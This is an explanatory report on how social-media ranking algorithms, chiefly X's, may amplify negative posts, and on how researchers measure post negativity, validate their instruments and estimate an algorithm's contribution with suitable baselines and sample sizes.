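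The weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, not counts of past actions, so a report does not cancel out 468 likes, although people often read the numbers that way. As *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains, rare actions need large weights to have any effect. A 0.01% chance of a report lowers a post's score by about 0.023 points, roughly as much as a 5% chance of a like raised it in August.

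Of the kinds of engagement a feed can rank by, replies contribute most to negativity, since users often reply to posts they dislike. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, as saying the system's prediction of replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts designed to provoke anger. Bier said that X then gave predicted replies to friends' posts a "15x boost", and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

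The August code contains a related rule, though the size differs. When the viewer and the poster follow each other, the rule adds 15 points to the usual reply weight of 5 for original posts, making it four times as large. A higher reply weight can reduce ragebait here because feed space is limited, so friends' posts that move up push strangers' posts down. Bier published no data with the claim, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

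X has also built more direct controls. According to Mick, it labels posts that push people to reply. Predicted replies to these posts do not count towards their ranking, according to a description in the code, but the final switch for this rule is outside the public code, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is on. Another rule, which X has switched off, would cut the scores of some strangers' posts by 70%. X calls it "negativity", but it applies to posts with more than seven reposts per 100 likes or with unusually many link clicks. It could therefore penalise a cheerful report of a medical breakthrough and miss a sad post that people like but seldom repost.

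### Does changing a weight change the feed?

Changing the weights in an engagement-ranking system may change a feed very little. Li and Gao rebuilt a version of X's 2023 ranking system and trained it on posts about the 2024 US election. Replacing the old weights with those of August 2026 barely changed the order of posts (the rank correlation was 0.995). It also did not significantly change the gap in exposure between posts linking to low-credibility and high-credibility websites.

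The predictions they report suggest why. Their model predicted replies often enough that replies made up about 80% of a typical post's score under the old weights and still a little over half under the new ones. Predictions for different actions also tend to rise together, because a post that interests people gets more of each action. But in the invented example, negative posts do better on replies and worse on likes. Changing the weights can reverse the order of two posts only if one does better on some actions and worse on others.

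However, Li and Gao's result is weak evidence about negativity. They compared posts by the credibility of the websites they link to, and a post that links to a low-credibility site can be positive in tone. Their model also made the same predictions about a post for every viewer, using 18 features of the account, the post and the time of day. The real system makes separate predictions for each viewer, so a new weight could change the feeds of people who often reply in anger while barely changing the average order.

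X's public code cannot settle the question. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 version from the finished feed back to the parts that produce it. They found 13 places where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. The components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. The release also contained code that the system no longer used, which a reader could easily have mistaken for live code.

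Later releases include more settings, but the weights alone are not enough to work out the sign of the covariance. That also requires the predicted probabilities for negative and other posts, which depend on models trained on private data. A post's reach also can't be calculated from its score alone. The Knight First Amendment Institute makes this point about paying subscribers, whose posts had their scores multiplied by two to four in 2023. Their reach could have grown by less or more than that, because it also depended on how users responded and how those responses then affected the ranking.

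### When behaviour is a poor guide to preferences

Users may want the bad news they read, so a positive covariance does not mean that they are worse off. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models when users' behaviour is a misleading guide to what they want. In the model, a platform wants to make its users happy but can observe only their engagement.

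Each user in the model has impulsive preferences for whatever is tempting at that moment, and deliberate preferences that weigh the value of the content against other uses of the time. Users decide whether to open the app based on their deliberate preferences, but once they start, their impulsive preferences can keep them scrolling after the session has stopped being worthwhile. The model therefore gives content two separate qualities, its value and its "moreishness", which is how strongly it tempts users to go on to the next item.

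A simplified version shows how the two can diverge. Suppose a visit to an app gives a user 12 units of value, after which nothing worthwhile is left to see. Each further post wastes one unit of time, and after each one the user has the same chance of being tempted to view another.

| Chance of viewing another post | Expected number of wasted posts | Net value of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | +8 |
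| 90% | 9 | +3 |
| 95% | 19 | −7 |

As the posts become more tempting, visits get longer and less valuable. In the last row, a user who foresees the loss stops opening the app. In the full model, too, engagement can rise steadily through a series of changes until users suddenly quit.

In the model, more engagement can also be a good sign. If the platform had found more worthwhile posts, visits would also have grown longer, and users would have been better off. A platform that looks only at session length cannot tell the two cases apart, so it could choose the wrong change even with good intentions.

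The model has no term for negativity, so it applies to negative posts only if they tend to be more tempting than valuable. That is plausible for a long exchange of insults but much less so for a flood warning. The model also assumes that the deliberate side's judgement is the user's true interest, which some people would dispute. Trussler and Soroka found that people's choices of news did not match their stated preferences. This fits the model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people give respectable answers in surveys.

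### How retraining can enlarge a difference

De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca point out in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) that small distortions can grow each time engineers retrain a ranking model on users' reactions to earlier feeds.

In the hypothetical feed described earlier, exposure is proportional to clicks and negative posts get 2.3% more of them. If the pool for each round has the same mix as the posts people saw in the round before, the odds of a post being negative are multiplied by 1.023 each time. The negative share then rises from 12.6% to 15.3% after ten rounds and to 31% after 50.

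Retraining makes a feed increasingly negative only if the results of one round change the next round's pool, predictions or behaviour. A model that correctly divides clicks by views will estimate the same 2.3% advantage however often engineers retrain it. If publishers keep supplying a fresh pool with 12.6% negative posts, the negative share of the posts people see will stay at about 12.9%.

People pay more attention to posts at the top of a feed, so a model that does not correct for position may overestimate how interesting those posts are. It may also count a lack of clicks on posts it never showed as a lack of interest. The pool of posts to be ranked can also depend on past behaviour. X's system searches for strangers' posts partly based on the viewer's recent actions, so a user who spends an evening arguing about immigration may find more posts on the subject in the next day's pool. Publishers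 may also change what they produce in response to what gets seen.

Other forces limit the growth. If bad news loses its advantage as it becomes common, the negative share settles where that advantage reaches zero. Platforms also sometimes show posts that the model would not have chosen, which gives neglected posts a chance to collect reactions. X's August code, for example, can lift one little-seen post by a small account to around the fifteenth position in a feed. A loop can therefore cause runaway negativity under certain conditions, but someone who sees only one day of a feed cannot tell whether those conditions hold.

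### What works against selection

A platform can ask a sample of users whether particular posts were worth their time, train a model to predict the answers, and add the prediction to the weighted sum. In the example above, if a reply counts as ten likes, the negative post leads by 0.09 to 0.08. If the model predicts that 30% of viewers would call the negative post worthwhile and 40% would say the same of the other post, a survey weight of 0.1 likes is enough to cancel the lead.

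Such a term would push down negative posts only when people consider them less worthwhile. This is better than penalising all bad news, because a flood warning could still score well and move up. The survey data is weak, however, because few people respond and those who do may differ from the rest. X's August code reserves a position in the feed for a survey, but that doesn't show that the answers affect the ranking.

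A "not interested" button provides a similar signal without a questionnaire, and its weight is large enough that even rare taps can change the ranking. With X's August weights, the negative post in the example scores 0.045 points and the other post 0.040. If the model predicted one more "not interested" tap per 8,600 views for the negative post, the 43.2-point penalty per tap would erase its lead. But such rare taps are hard to predict accurately. A tap can also come from boredom with golf as easily as from distress at a war, and many people who dislike a post scroll past it without tapping.

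Platforms can also demote posts that a classifier places in an unwanted category. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tried this in one part of a six-month experiment with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X. A browser extension moved posts up if a classifier detected qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and down if it detected insults, attacks on identity or moral outrage. Across all five alternative rankings, active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. These changes are small, but they do not isolate the effect of demotion, because most of the rankings did not demote toxic posts.

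Demoting one kind of content can help another. Li and Gao propose lowering the score of any post that the model expects to draw few replies and quotes, because they regard replies and quotes as more thoughtful than likes and reposts. In their simulation, this reduced the share of exposure that went to low-credibility posts by up to about 8%. But the rule would protect a post that provokes hundreds of furious replies, and Bier blamed predicted replies for ragebait. A platform that adopted the rule might show less misinformation but more hostility.

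A platform could also judge a ranking by whether users keep coming back over months. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user's deliberate side decides whether to open the app, which is a reason to prefer this measure to session length. A platform with this goal would avoid the 95% row in the table above, because its users would leave. But it would have less reason to prefer the 80% row to the 90% row, because a visit is still worth making in both. Ranking for retention may therefore remove negative content that drives people away but leave content that only makes their visits worse.

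Satisfaction and retention are also hard to optimise for because, as De Pasquale and colleagues note, data are sparse and feedback is delayed. A platform can record a click within seconds of showing a post, but when a user quits in June, it has to work out which of the thousands of posts they may have seen since March contributed. Many people also return to an app out of habit rather than by deliberate choice.

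## How can the negativity of a post be measured?

The formula for selection in a ranked feed requires a negativity score for every post. A study may cover millions of posts, so researchers usually score them with software, using methods that range from lists of unpleasant words to language models that follow written instructions. All of these methods make mistakes, and some mistakes can hide a real difference between two feeds or create a false one.

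### Negative events and negative tone

A post can be negative because of what happened or because of how the writer describes it. "Eleven miners died when a tunnel collapsed on Tuesday" reports a terrible event in a flat tone. "The new biscuit recipe is a disgrace and whoever approved it should be ashamed" is a furious post about a trivial event. An instrument that detects only tone or only events will miss one of these posts.

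Talaga and colleagues counted both kinds because they doubted that coders could reliably tell them apart. They told coders to class a post as negative if it reported an event such as a serious crime, a disaster or a fatal accident, or if its language was clearly negative overall. The negative category excluded posts with mixed feelings, most follow-up stories about old crimes, neutral counts of new COVID-19 cases, and fighting between armies unless the post mentioned harm to civilians or unusual cruelty. These rules are defensible, but they help explain why only about one post in eight was negative. Counting every report of a battle or a murder trial would give a higher figure for the same posts.

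### Word lists

The simplest method uses a list of words classed as positive or negative. LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) calculates the percentage of a text's words that fall into categories such as positive and negative emotion. VADER, the dictionary that Watson and colleagues used, gives each listed word a score above or below zero. If an article's listed words scored +2, −1 and −3, their average would be about −0.67 and the article would count as negative. Unlisted words don't affect this average.

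Watson and colleagues used this crude method partly because their archive of articles replaces ten of every 200 words with an "@" symbol, which rules out tools that need complete sentences. They also wanted to separate negative wording from negative subjects so they could control for an article's topic.

A plain word count ignores context, so it scores "the recession is over" as negative and gives "cool" the same score in "a cool jacket" and "a cool reception". Some tools add rules for phrases such as "not good", but these rules do not solve the wider problem. Boukes, van de Velde and colleagues (2020), in *What's the Tone?*, compared five ready-made tools with human coding of Dutch economic news. The tools agreed little with one another, although the researchers had expected an easy test because almost everyone agrees that rising unemployment is bad. The tools also matched the human coders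 no better on headlines than on full articles. A short word list written for economic news did as well as the large general ones.

This disagreement lets researchers choose the answer they prefer, even unintentionally. Chan, Bajjalieh and colleagues (2021), in *Four best practices for measuring news sentiment using ‘off-the-shelf’ dictionaries*, tested 37 dictionary-based scores on one large collection of news. The statistical significance of the relationship between news tone and approval of the US president depended on the score they used.

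Short posts are especially hard to score with word lists. Watson and colleagues also collected about six million tweets that linked to the articles, and roughly 35% of these contained no word in the VADER list. The rest contained just over two on average, so a single word could often decide the label. Word lists do have the advantage that anyone can rerun the same list years later and get the same scores.

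### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, so it can learn that "the recession is over" is good news. Talaga and colleagues built theirs on a language model that already covered 100 languages. They tested it on posts left out of its training, using the F1 score, which is 1 when there are no missed cases or false alarms and falls as either increases. The score was 0.91 overall and ranged from 0.88 for British posts to 0.95 for American ones.

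Their published examples include some doubtful labels. The classifier gave a negative label to a post about care homes that had learned from the SARS epidemic and acted quickly against COVID-19. It gave a non-negative label to the plainly hostile headline "Brainless Troll Gets SCHOOLED By Scholar". A classifier also works best on text that resembles its training examples, so one trained on posts by news outlets may do much worse on jokes between friends, which fill a large part of many feeds.

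### Toxicity scores

Many studies of hostility online use Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study the API and concluded that it was never fit for the central role researchers gave it (*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, 2026).

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion, but the annotators who labelled its training data could apply the label for either reason alone. A score of 0.8 reflects the model's confidence that a comment is toxic, calibrated as if half of all comments were toxic. It does not mean that the comment is very toxic or that 80% of readers would object to it. Researchers have to choose their own cut-off, and they often don't report it.

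Perspective scores a text without information about its author or audience, so it often flags text that argues against hatred. Early versions scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. In one test, the same insult scored 0.97 in English but 0.10 in Hindi. The score can also perform poorly when researchers use it to measure something slightly different from toxicity. On tweets by members of the US Congress, even the best cut-off gave an F1 score of 0.33 against human judgments of incivility.

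Jigsaw also sometimes retrained the model without announcing it. When researchers rescored one well-known set of texts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A study that scored each year's posts in the year they were written could therefore mistake a model update for a change in how people write. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. After that, nobody will be able to check old results by rerunning the tool, although Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts.

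Toxicity and negativity are different properties, so studies that cover both need a separate instrument for each. Brady, Doyle and colleagues used Perspective to score toxicity on Bluesky and built their own classifiers for moral and emotional content (*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*).

### Language models with a written definition

Researchers can now give a large language model a codebook (a written definition with rules for difficult cases) and ask it to label each post. They need no training examples, and they can ask about the event and the tone separately.

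Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested this approach on texts from 14 political science studies. The three of them, all doctoral students, labelled 100 texts from each study without discussing them, and 13 language models labelled the same texts from the same codebooks. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Leaving aside the oldest model, the average results were:

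| Tasks | Agreement among the three people | Agreement between people and models |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. They also did better than 165 crowd workers, who labelled a smaller set of the texts. This supersedes a main finding of *The Validity of Sentiment Analysis* (2021), that trained coders and crowd workers outperformed every automatic method on Dutch economic headlines. Its other main finding, that no dictionary came close to acceptable validity, still holds.

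The concept being measured mattered more than the choice of model. Agreement among the three people (alpha) was 0.87 for negative campaigning but −0.02 for emotive rhetoric, which is no better than chance. On a third task, about an adversary's domestic politics, a clearer codebook raised alpha from about 0.27 to 0.64. The codebook also made most of the recent models agree more with people, though two small models did worse with the longer instructions. A researcher studying feeds will probably gain more from defining "negative" carefully than from switching to a newer model.

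However, giving a model a definition does not always help. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examined how models judge slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed, and found low agreement with human judgments. Adding definitions to the prompt improved some judgments and worsened others, and the models often restated the definition instead of reasoning about the context. Agreement with human judgments does not prove that a model is accurate, since people and models may misread a post in the same way.

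### Coders and readers

Human coders are slow and expensive, but every other instrument depends on them, either for training examples or to check its results. Coders disagree partly because some posts are ambiguous. In Nakamura and colleagues' better-defined tasks, models matched one person's label about 89% of the time when the other two people agreed, but only 66% when those two disagreed. A model's label is therefore not necessarily wrong when it differs from a coder's.

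Besides having coders judge a post, researchers can ask users, just after they see it, how it made them feel on a scale from very bad to very good. This is the most direct measure of whether a feed is unpleasant for the person using it. A coder's single label for a post about a last-minute goal cannot represent both the delight of one team's supporters and the dismay of the other's. Researchers can also ask how activated the reader feels, to separate arousal from valence.

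These reports can be biased, because someone who is already miserable may rate everything lower, and people who guess the purpose of the study may exaggerate. Questions interrupt normal scrolling, so each person can rate only a few posts. The ratings are also a poor measure of hostility, because a reader may feel bad about a friendly post, such as a photograph of a party they missed.

### Sarcasm, quotations, images and video

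A word list that includes "brilliant" may well score "Oh brilliant, another cancelled train" as positive, although it is a complaint. A good language model will probably detect the sarcasm, because a cancelled train is usually bad news. "What a marvellous speech by the minister" is harder to classify, since its meaning depends on who wrote it and what they usually think of the minister. The coder or model needs the author's name and the post they were replying to, and some posts will remain unclear even then.

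Some posts quote hostile words from someone else. A newspaper may report that a senator called judges "parasites", and a user may repeat a racist insult to condemn it. Quoted words should count if a study measures how much hostile language people see, but not if it measures how hostile users are. The codebook needs to specify whether coders should count them.

Measures based only on text can miss the main content of a post. About 15% of the posts in Talaga and colleagues' data were videos or photographs, and the classifier was applied only to the accompanying words. "One year ago today" could be the caption to a wedding picture or to a video of a burning school. Transcribing speech recovers some of the meaning but not a speaker's expression or a silent image. Models that process pictures and sound can score more of the post, though researchers should check the scores against those of human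 coders who have watched the whole video.

### How to validate an instrument

The most useful check of an instrument starts with a random sample of posts from each feed being compared. At least two coders, preferably three, label each post independently. They see the post as the user saw it but aren't told which feed it came from or how the instrument scored it. The researcher then measures how well the coders agree, settles the disputed cases and compares the results with the instrument's labels.

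Sensitivity is the share of truly negative posts that the instrument labels negative, and specificity is the share of other posts that it labels not negative. Researchers studying feeds should calculate both for each feed and each major topic, because a good overall average can hide a bad result for a topic such as political videos.

Agreement statistics need care when negative posts are rare. Krippendorff's alpha compares the coders' disagreement with what chance would produce:

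alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Suppose two coders disagree on 10% of posts. If half the posts are negative, chance would produce about 50% disagreement, so alpha is 0.80. If only 10% are negative, chance would produce about 18%, and alpha falls to 0.44. Four of the studies that Nakamura and colleagues repeated show this pattern, with raw agreement above 85% but alpha below 0.45. It is best to report both raw agreement and alpha.

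*Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) offers a small example of such a check. Two researchers and GPT-4 each labelled 100 Reddit posts. On a similar chance-corrected scale, agreement between GPT-4 and the researchers was between 0.48 and 0.61, while agreement between the two researchers was only 0.42. This supports using the model in place of a second coder, but it also means that the categories were hard to apply.

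A test set with extra negative posts can overstate how reliable a classifier's "negative" labels would be on a real feed. Talaga and colleagues' classifier had almost equal F1 scores for negative and other posts, which implies that roughly half of the test posts were negative. Suppose its sensitivity and specificity were both 0.90. In a feed of 1,000 posts, 120 of them negative, it would flag 196 posts as negative, 108 correctly and 88 wrongly, so nearly half of the flagged posts would be false alarms. The real classifier flagged a smaller share of posts. Either it was more accurate on ordinary posts than on the test set, or the true share of negative posts was well below 12%.

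A random sample has the opposite problem, because it contains few negative posts. If 12% of 200 posts are negative, there are only 24 to estimate sensitivity from. An instrument that finds 18 of them has an estimated sensitivity of 0.75, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.88. Researchers can code extra posts that the instrument flagged if they then weight the results to match the whole feed. Without weighting, a sample with these extra posts can be used to test agreement but not to estimate prevalence. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) reports this limit for its own validation of emotional-support ratings.

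Nakamura and colleagues suggest running several language models and having people review the posts on which the models disagree, since these tend to reveal gaps in the codebook. If some posts remain ambiguous, they propose reporting the negative share as a range. For example, if 100 of 1,000 posts are clearly negative and another 60 are ambiguous, the negative share is between 10% and 16%. When the ranges for two feeds overlap, the result of the comparison depends on how the researcher classifies the ambiguous posts.

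### What errors do to a comparison

An imperfect instrument reports a mixture of correct detections and false alarms:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

If sensitivity and specificity are the same in both feeds, subtracting one observed share from the other gives:

observed difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose that 12% of posts in a chronological feed and 18% in a ranked feed are negative, and that the instrument has a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.90. For every 1,000 posts in each feed, it would produce these results:

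| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Truly negative posts | 120 | 180 |
| Negative posts correctly flagged | 90 | 135 |
| Other posts wrongly flagged | 88 | 82 |
| Total flagged | 178 | 217 |

The observed shares are 17.8% and 21.7%, so the true difference of 6 percentage points shrinks to 3.9 (6 × 0.65), and the true amplification ratio of 1.5 shrinks to 1.22. False alarms cause all of the distortion in the ratio because they add a similar number of posts to both totals. With perfect specificity, the ratio would be 1.5 even though the instrument missed a quarter of the negative posts. With perfect sensitivity and the same specificity of 0.90, it would be only 1.26.

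Equal errors of this kind make a real effect look smaller, but they cannot create one or reverse its direction unless the instrument is worse than chance. Researchers can also undo them if they know the two rates:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the chronological feed, this gives (0.178 − 0.10) / 0.65 = 0.12, the correct answer.

Errors that differ between feeds are more dangerous because they can make ranking appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose both feeds are actually 12% negative, but specificity is 0.90 in the chronological feed and 0.85 in the ranked one. The measured rates would be 17.8% and 22.2%, a ratio of 1.25, which is larger than the ratio measured for the real 50% increase.

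This can happen even if the instrument's accuracy on each topic is the same in both feeds. For example, its specificity might be 0.95 for sport and 0.80 for politics. If politics makes up a third of the non-negative posts in the chronological feed and two-thirds in the ranked feed, and the rest are about sport, the average specificity is 0.90 in the chronological feed and 0.85 in the ranked feed. The ranked feed would then seem to select for negative content even if it only showed more politics.

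Unequal errors can also hide an effect. If the true shares are again 12% and 18%, but the ranked feed contains more videos, in which the instrument often misses negativity, its sensitivity in that feed might fall from 0.75 to 0.53. It would then report about 17.8% for both feeds. Collecting more posts would not remove the error and would make the wrong answer look more precise. Researchers can correct for this by measuring sensitivity and specificity separately in each feed and adjusting each share with that feed's figures.

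## How can a ranking algorithm's share in a feed's negativity be measured?

A ranking algorithm's contribution to a feed's negativity is the difference in negativity between the posts users see under the live ranking and those they would see under a specified alternative, with the same users, pool of posts and moment. Nobody can observe both feeds for the same user at the same moment, so every method has to reconstruct or approximate the feed the user did not get.

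For one user at one moment, the quantity is:

contribution = (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …) − (w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

L₁ is the negativity score of the post the live ranking puts first, A₁ is the score of the post the alternative ranking would put first, and w₁ is the share of the user's views that goes to the first position. The weights add up to 1. Averaging the result over many users and moments gives a figure for the platform.

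Each of the three conditions rules out another explanation for a difference between feeds. People who switch to a chronological feed may follow more negative accounts than people who keep the default. A ranked feed from Monday and a chronological feed from Tuesday will differ if an airliner crashes on Monday night. Two feeds that draw on different pools of posts can differ before any ranking takes place.

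The definition leaves out slower effects. If ranking leads newspapers to write gloomier stories, those stories enter both feeds, and the subtraction cancels their effect. A result near zero would therefore not show that the algorithm has no influence.

### The choice of baseline

Researchers have used several alternatives as baselines, and each gives the word "contribution" a different meaning.

| Baseline | What the comparison measures | What it leaves mixed in |
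|---|---|---|
| All posts on the platform | Everything that separates a user's feed from the platform's total output | The user's own choice of accounts, topics and language |
| All recent posts from followed accounts | Selection among those posts, plus the addition of strangers' posts | The platform's past suggestions about whom to follow |
| The candidate pool in random order | The final ranking step | Nothing from the ranking step, but it misses any negativity that the search for candidates added |
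| Chronological order | The effect of a switch that users of some platforms can make themselves | Recency and strangers' posts |
| The same ranker with one signal removed | The contribution of that signal | Overlap with the signals that remain |

Researchers who ignore users' own choices can wrongly blame the algorithm for what users see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of YouTube, whose recommendations many people blamed for leading viewers to extreme channels. Later studies found that viewers often reached those channels through subscriptions and links on other websites. Comparing a user's feed with all posts on the platform has the same weakness, because a user who follows six war reporters will have a grim feed under any ranking.

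A chronological baseline controls for whom the user follows, but timing can still skew the comparison. The newest 50 posts may cover ten minutes for someone who follows 1,000 busy accounts and four days for someone who follows 50 quiet ones. A ranked feed can also keep showing posts about a disaster after newer posts have replaced them in the chronological feed, so the chronological feed may be more negative at first and less negative a day later. Collecting feeds at many different times reduces this problem. Randomly sampling posts that followed accounts made in the past 24 hours removes most of it, though an account that posts 40 times a day still gets 40 times the space of one that posts once.

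Chronological feeds usually show posts only from accounts the user follows, whereas many ranked feeds also show posts from other accounts. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) confirmed from participants' feeds that X's algorithm in 2023 both reordered posts and added some from accounts the user did not follow. A simple comparison of the chronological and ranked feeds measures the combined effect of both changes. That is enough for a user choosing between the feeds, but an engineer who wants to reduce negativity needs to know which change caused it.

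The most precise comparison removes one signal from the ranker. An engineer can set the weight of predicted replies to zero and rank the same pool of posts again. Signals overlap, so their separate contributions need not add up to the contribution of the whole ranker. If the posts that attract replies also attract quotes, removing either signal may barely change the order, while removing both changes it a great deal. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison, because it requires the platform's predictions for each user.

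None of these baselines shows whether users would have deliberately chosen the extra negative posts. Milli and colleagues point out that someone may prefer the more emotional posts from the accounts they follow but have no button for selecting them. The researchers therefore asked participants which posts they wanted to see and built another comparison feed from the posts each person valued most. A ranked feed that is more negative than this one departs from users' stated preferences, which is a different finding from being more negative than a chronological feed.

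### One feed, two amplification ratios

Suppose that on some platform, 12% of all posts are negative, compared with 15% of posts from the accounts users follow and 18% of posts in their ranked feeds. The amplification ratio is 18/12 = 1.5 if the baseline is all posts, and 18/15 = 1.2 if the baseline is posts from followed accounts.

One newspaper could report that the feed increases negativity by 50% and another that it increases it by 20%, and both calculations would be correct. The 50% increase combines a factor of 1.25 (15/12) from whom people follow with a factor of 1.2 from what happens afterwards, since 1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5.

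Platforms influence whom people follow, so the 1.25 should not be attributed entirely to users. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithmic feed led people to follow accounts that they kept following after switching it off. A chronological feed collected today can therefore reflect ranking from years ago. The ratio of 1.2 may thus understate the algorithm's influence over time, while 1.5 overstates it by including choices that users would have made anyway.

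The ratio of 1.2 also combines two processes: adding posts from strangers and reordering posts from followed accounts. Suppose that half of the ranked feed comes from strangers and half from followed accounts, and that 20% of the strangers' posts and 16% of the followed accounts' posts are negative. The average is still 18%, but strangers contribute 2.5 points of the three-point rise above 15%, and followed accounts contribute half a point. The platform could remove most of the rise by showing fewer posts from strangers, without changing how it orders posts from followed accounts.

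Researchers should report the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds' shares of negative posts in percentage points, as well as the ratio. A rise from 1% to 2% doubles the share but adds only one negative post in 100, while a rise from 40% to 50% adds ten with a ratio of only 1.25. Overlap between the feeds reduces the difference, because posts that appear in both cannot contribute to it. If the feeds have 40% of their posts in common, an overall difference of three points means a difference of five points among the remaining posts.

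### Weighting by position and viewing

A post at the top of a feed gets more views than one near the bottom, so two feeds with the same share of negative posts can give users different amounts of negativity. In this invented example, each feed has five posts, two of them negative:

| Position | Chance that the user sees it | Ranked feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | Negative | Other |
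| 2 | 80% | Other | Other |
| 3 | 60% | Negative | Other |
| 4 | 40% | Other | Negative |
| 5 | 20% | Other | Negative |

In both feeds, 40% of the posts are negative. The posts' chances of being seen add up to 3.0 in each feed, so weighting posts by those chances gives a negative share of (1.0 + 0.6) / 3.0 = 53% for the ranked feed and (0.4 + 0.2) / 3.0 = 20% for the chronological one.

Using the same weights for both feeds measures what the algorithm shows people. Weighting posts by the seconds people spend on them also includes their reaction. If a user spends 12 seconds on each negative post and six on each other post, negative posts take up about 31% of viewing time in a feed that is 18% negative, and about 26% in a feed that is 15% negative. The gap grows from three percentage points to more than four without any change in the ranking. Both measures are useful, but only the one with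 fixed weights isolates the order of the posts.

The number of posts sampled from each feed also affects the result. Milli and colleagues analysed the first ten posts in each feed, while Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100. A ranker that concentrates negative posts at the top would look worse in a study of ten posts than in a study of 100, even if the feeds were identical. The size of the pool of posts being ranked matters too. A referee of Brady and colleagues' experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, asked how many posts there would be to rank, since someone who reads the whole pool sees the same posts in any order.

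### Why 25,000 posts can be worth 7,200

Posts from one person's feed resemble one another. A user who follows news accounts sees many negative posts, a user who follows potters sees few, and a hundred more posts from either of them reveal little about everybody else. Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, the share of all the variation in negativity that lies between users. The effective sample size is the number of independent posts that would give an equally precise average:

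effective sample = total posts / (1 + (posts per user − 1) × intraclass correlation)

A study that samples 50 posts from each of 500 users' feeds has 25,000 posts. If the intraclass correlation is 0.05, dividing that total by 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45 gives an effective sample of about 7,200. For a feed that is 18% negative, the 95% margin of error is then about ±0.9 percentage points. A researcher who treated all 25,000 posts as independent would report ±0.5 points and might mistake chance variation for a real difference.

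| Users | Posts per user | Total posts | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 25,000 | 7,200 |
| 500 | 100 | 50,000 | 8,400 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 | 14,500 |

Doubling the posts per user adds about 1,200 effective observations, while doubling the number of users adds about 7,200. Even an unlimited number of posts from 500 users could not raise the effective sample above 10,000.

Collecting both feeds from every user helps more. The researcher subtracts one feed's negativity from the other's for each user and averages the differences, so a user's preference for negative accounts largely cancels out. Milli and colleagues tested their results with paired permutation tests, which repeatedly swap the labels "ranked" and "chronological" at random within each user's data and count how often the average difference is at least as large as the real one.

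Even with pairing, observations from different participants are not fully independent, because one viral video can appear in hundreds of their feeds. If that video is negative, it can create much of the difference alone. The analysis should therefore allow for clustering by post as well as by user, or at least check whether the result holds without the most widely shown posts.

If different users see different versions of the feed, the researcher needs a larger sample. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, give a rule of thumb for the number of users in each version:

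users per version ≈ 16 × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across users, and δ is the smallest difference the experiment should be able to detect. The rule gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Suppose the outcome is the negative share of each user's first 50 posts, with an average of 15% and the same intraclass correlation as before. Then σ is about 9.4 percentage points:

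| Difference to detect | Users needed per version |
|---|---|
| 3 percentage points | 160 |
| 1 percentage point | 1,400 |
| 0.3 percentage points | 15,600 |

An academic team could detect the effect in the first row and perhaps the one in the second. The third row corresponds to the rise from 12.6% to 12.9% in the earlier example where exposure followed clicks, and in practice only a platform could detect it this way.

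Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. Kohavi and colleagues re-examined a published claim, based on 919 visits to a website, that rounded buttons raised click rates by 55%. Their three experiments, with about two to three million users each, found increases of 0.16% to 0.73%, none statistically significant. An enormous effect found in an audit of a few dozen feeds is suspect for the same reason.

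### Ways of getting the data

Of the six available methods, only assigning users at random to different feed settings lets outsiders run a randomised experiment on real users with a platform's live algorithm, but it cannot isolate the effect of a single ranking signal.

| Method | What it can identify | Main cost | Likely failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | The difference between two feeds for a real user at one moment | Recruiting volunteers and repairing the software when the site changes | It misses phone apps, and volunteers may be unusual |
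| Data donation | What people watched, liked or posted over months | Participants' time, and protection of private records | Files may omit posts that people scrolled past, and contain no comparison feed |
| Automated test accounts | How the live algorithm responds to one scripted habit | Programming and constant maintenance | Accounts lack real histories, and platforms may detect and block them |
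| Researcher-built feeds | The effect of an algorithm whose every detail is known | Building the feed and attracting people to it | The algorithm or setting may not resemble a commercial platform |
| Random assignment to feed settings | The effect of a platform's own feed over weeks | Paying thousands of participants | People drop out, ignore the assignment or carry over earlier effects |
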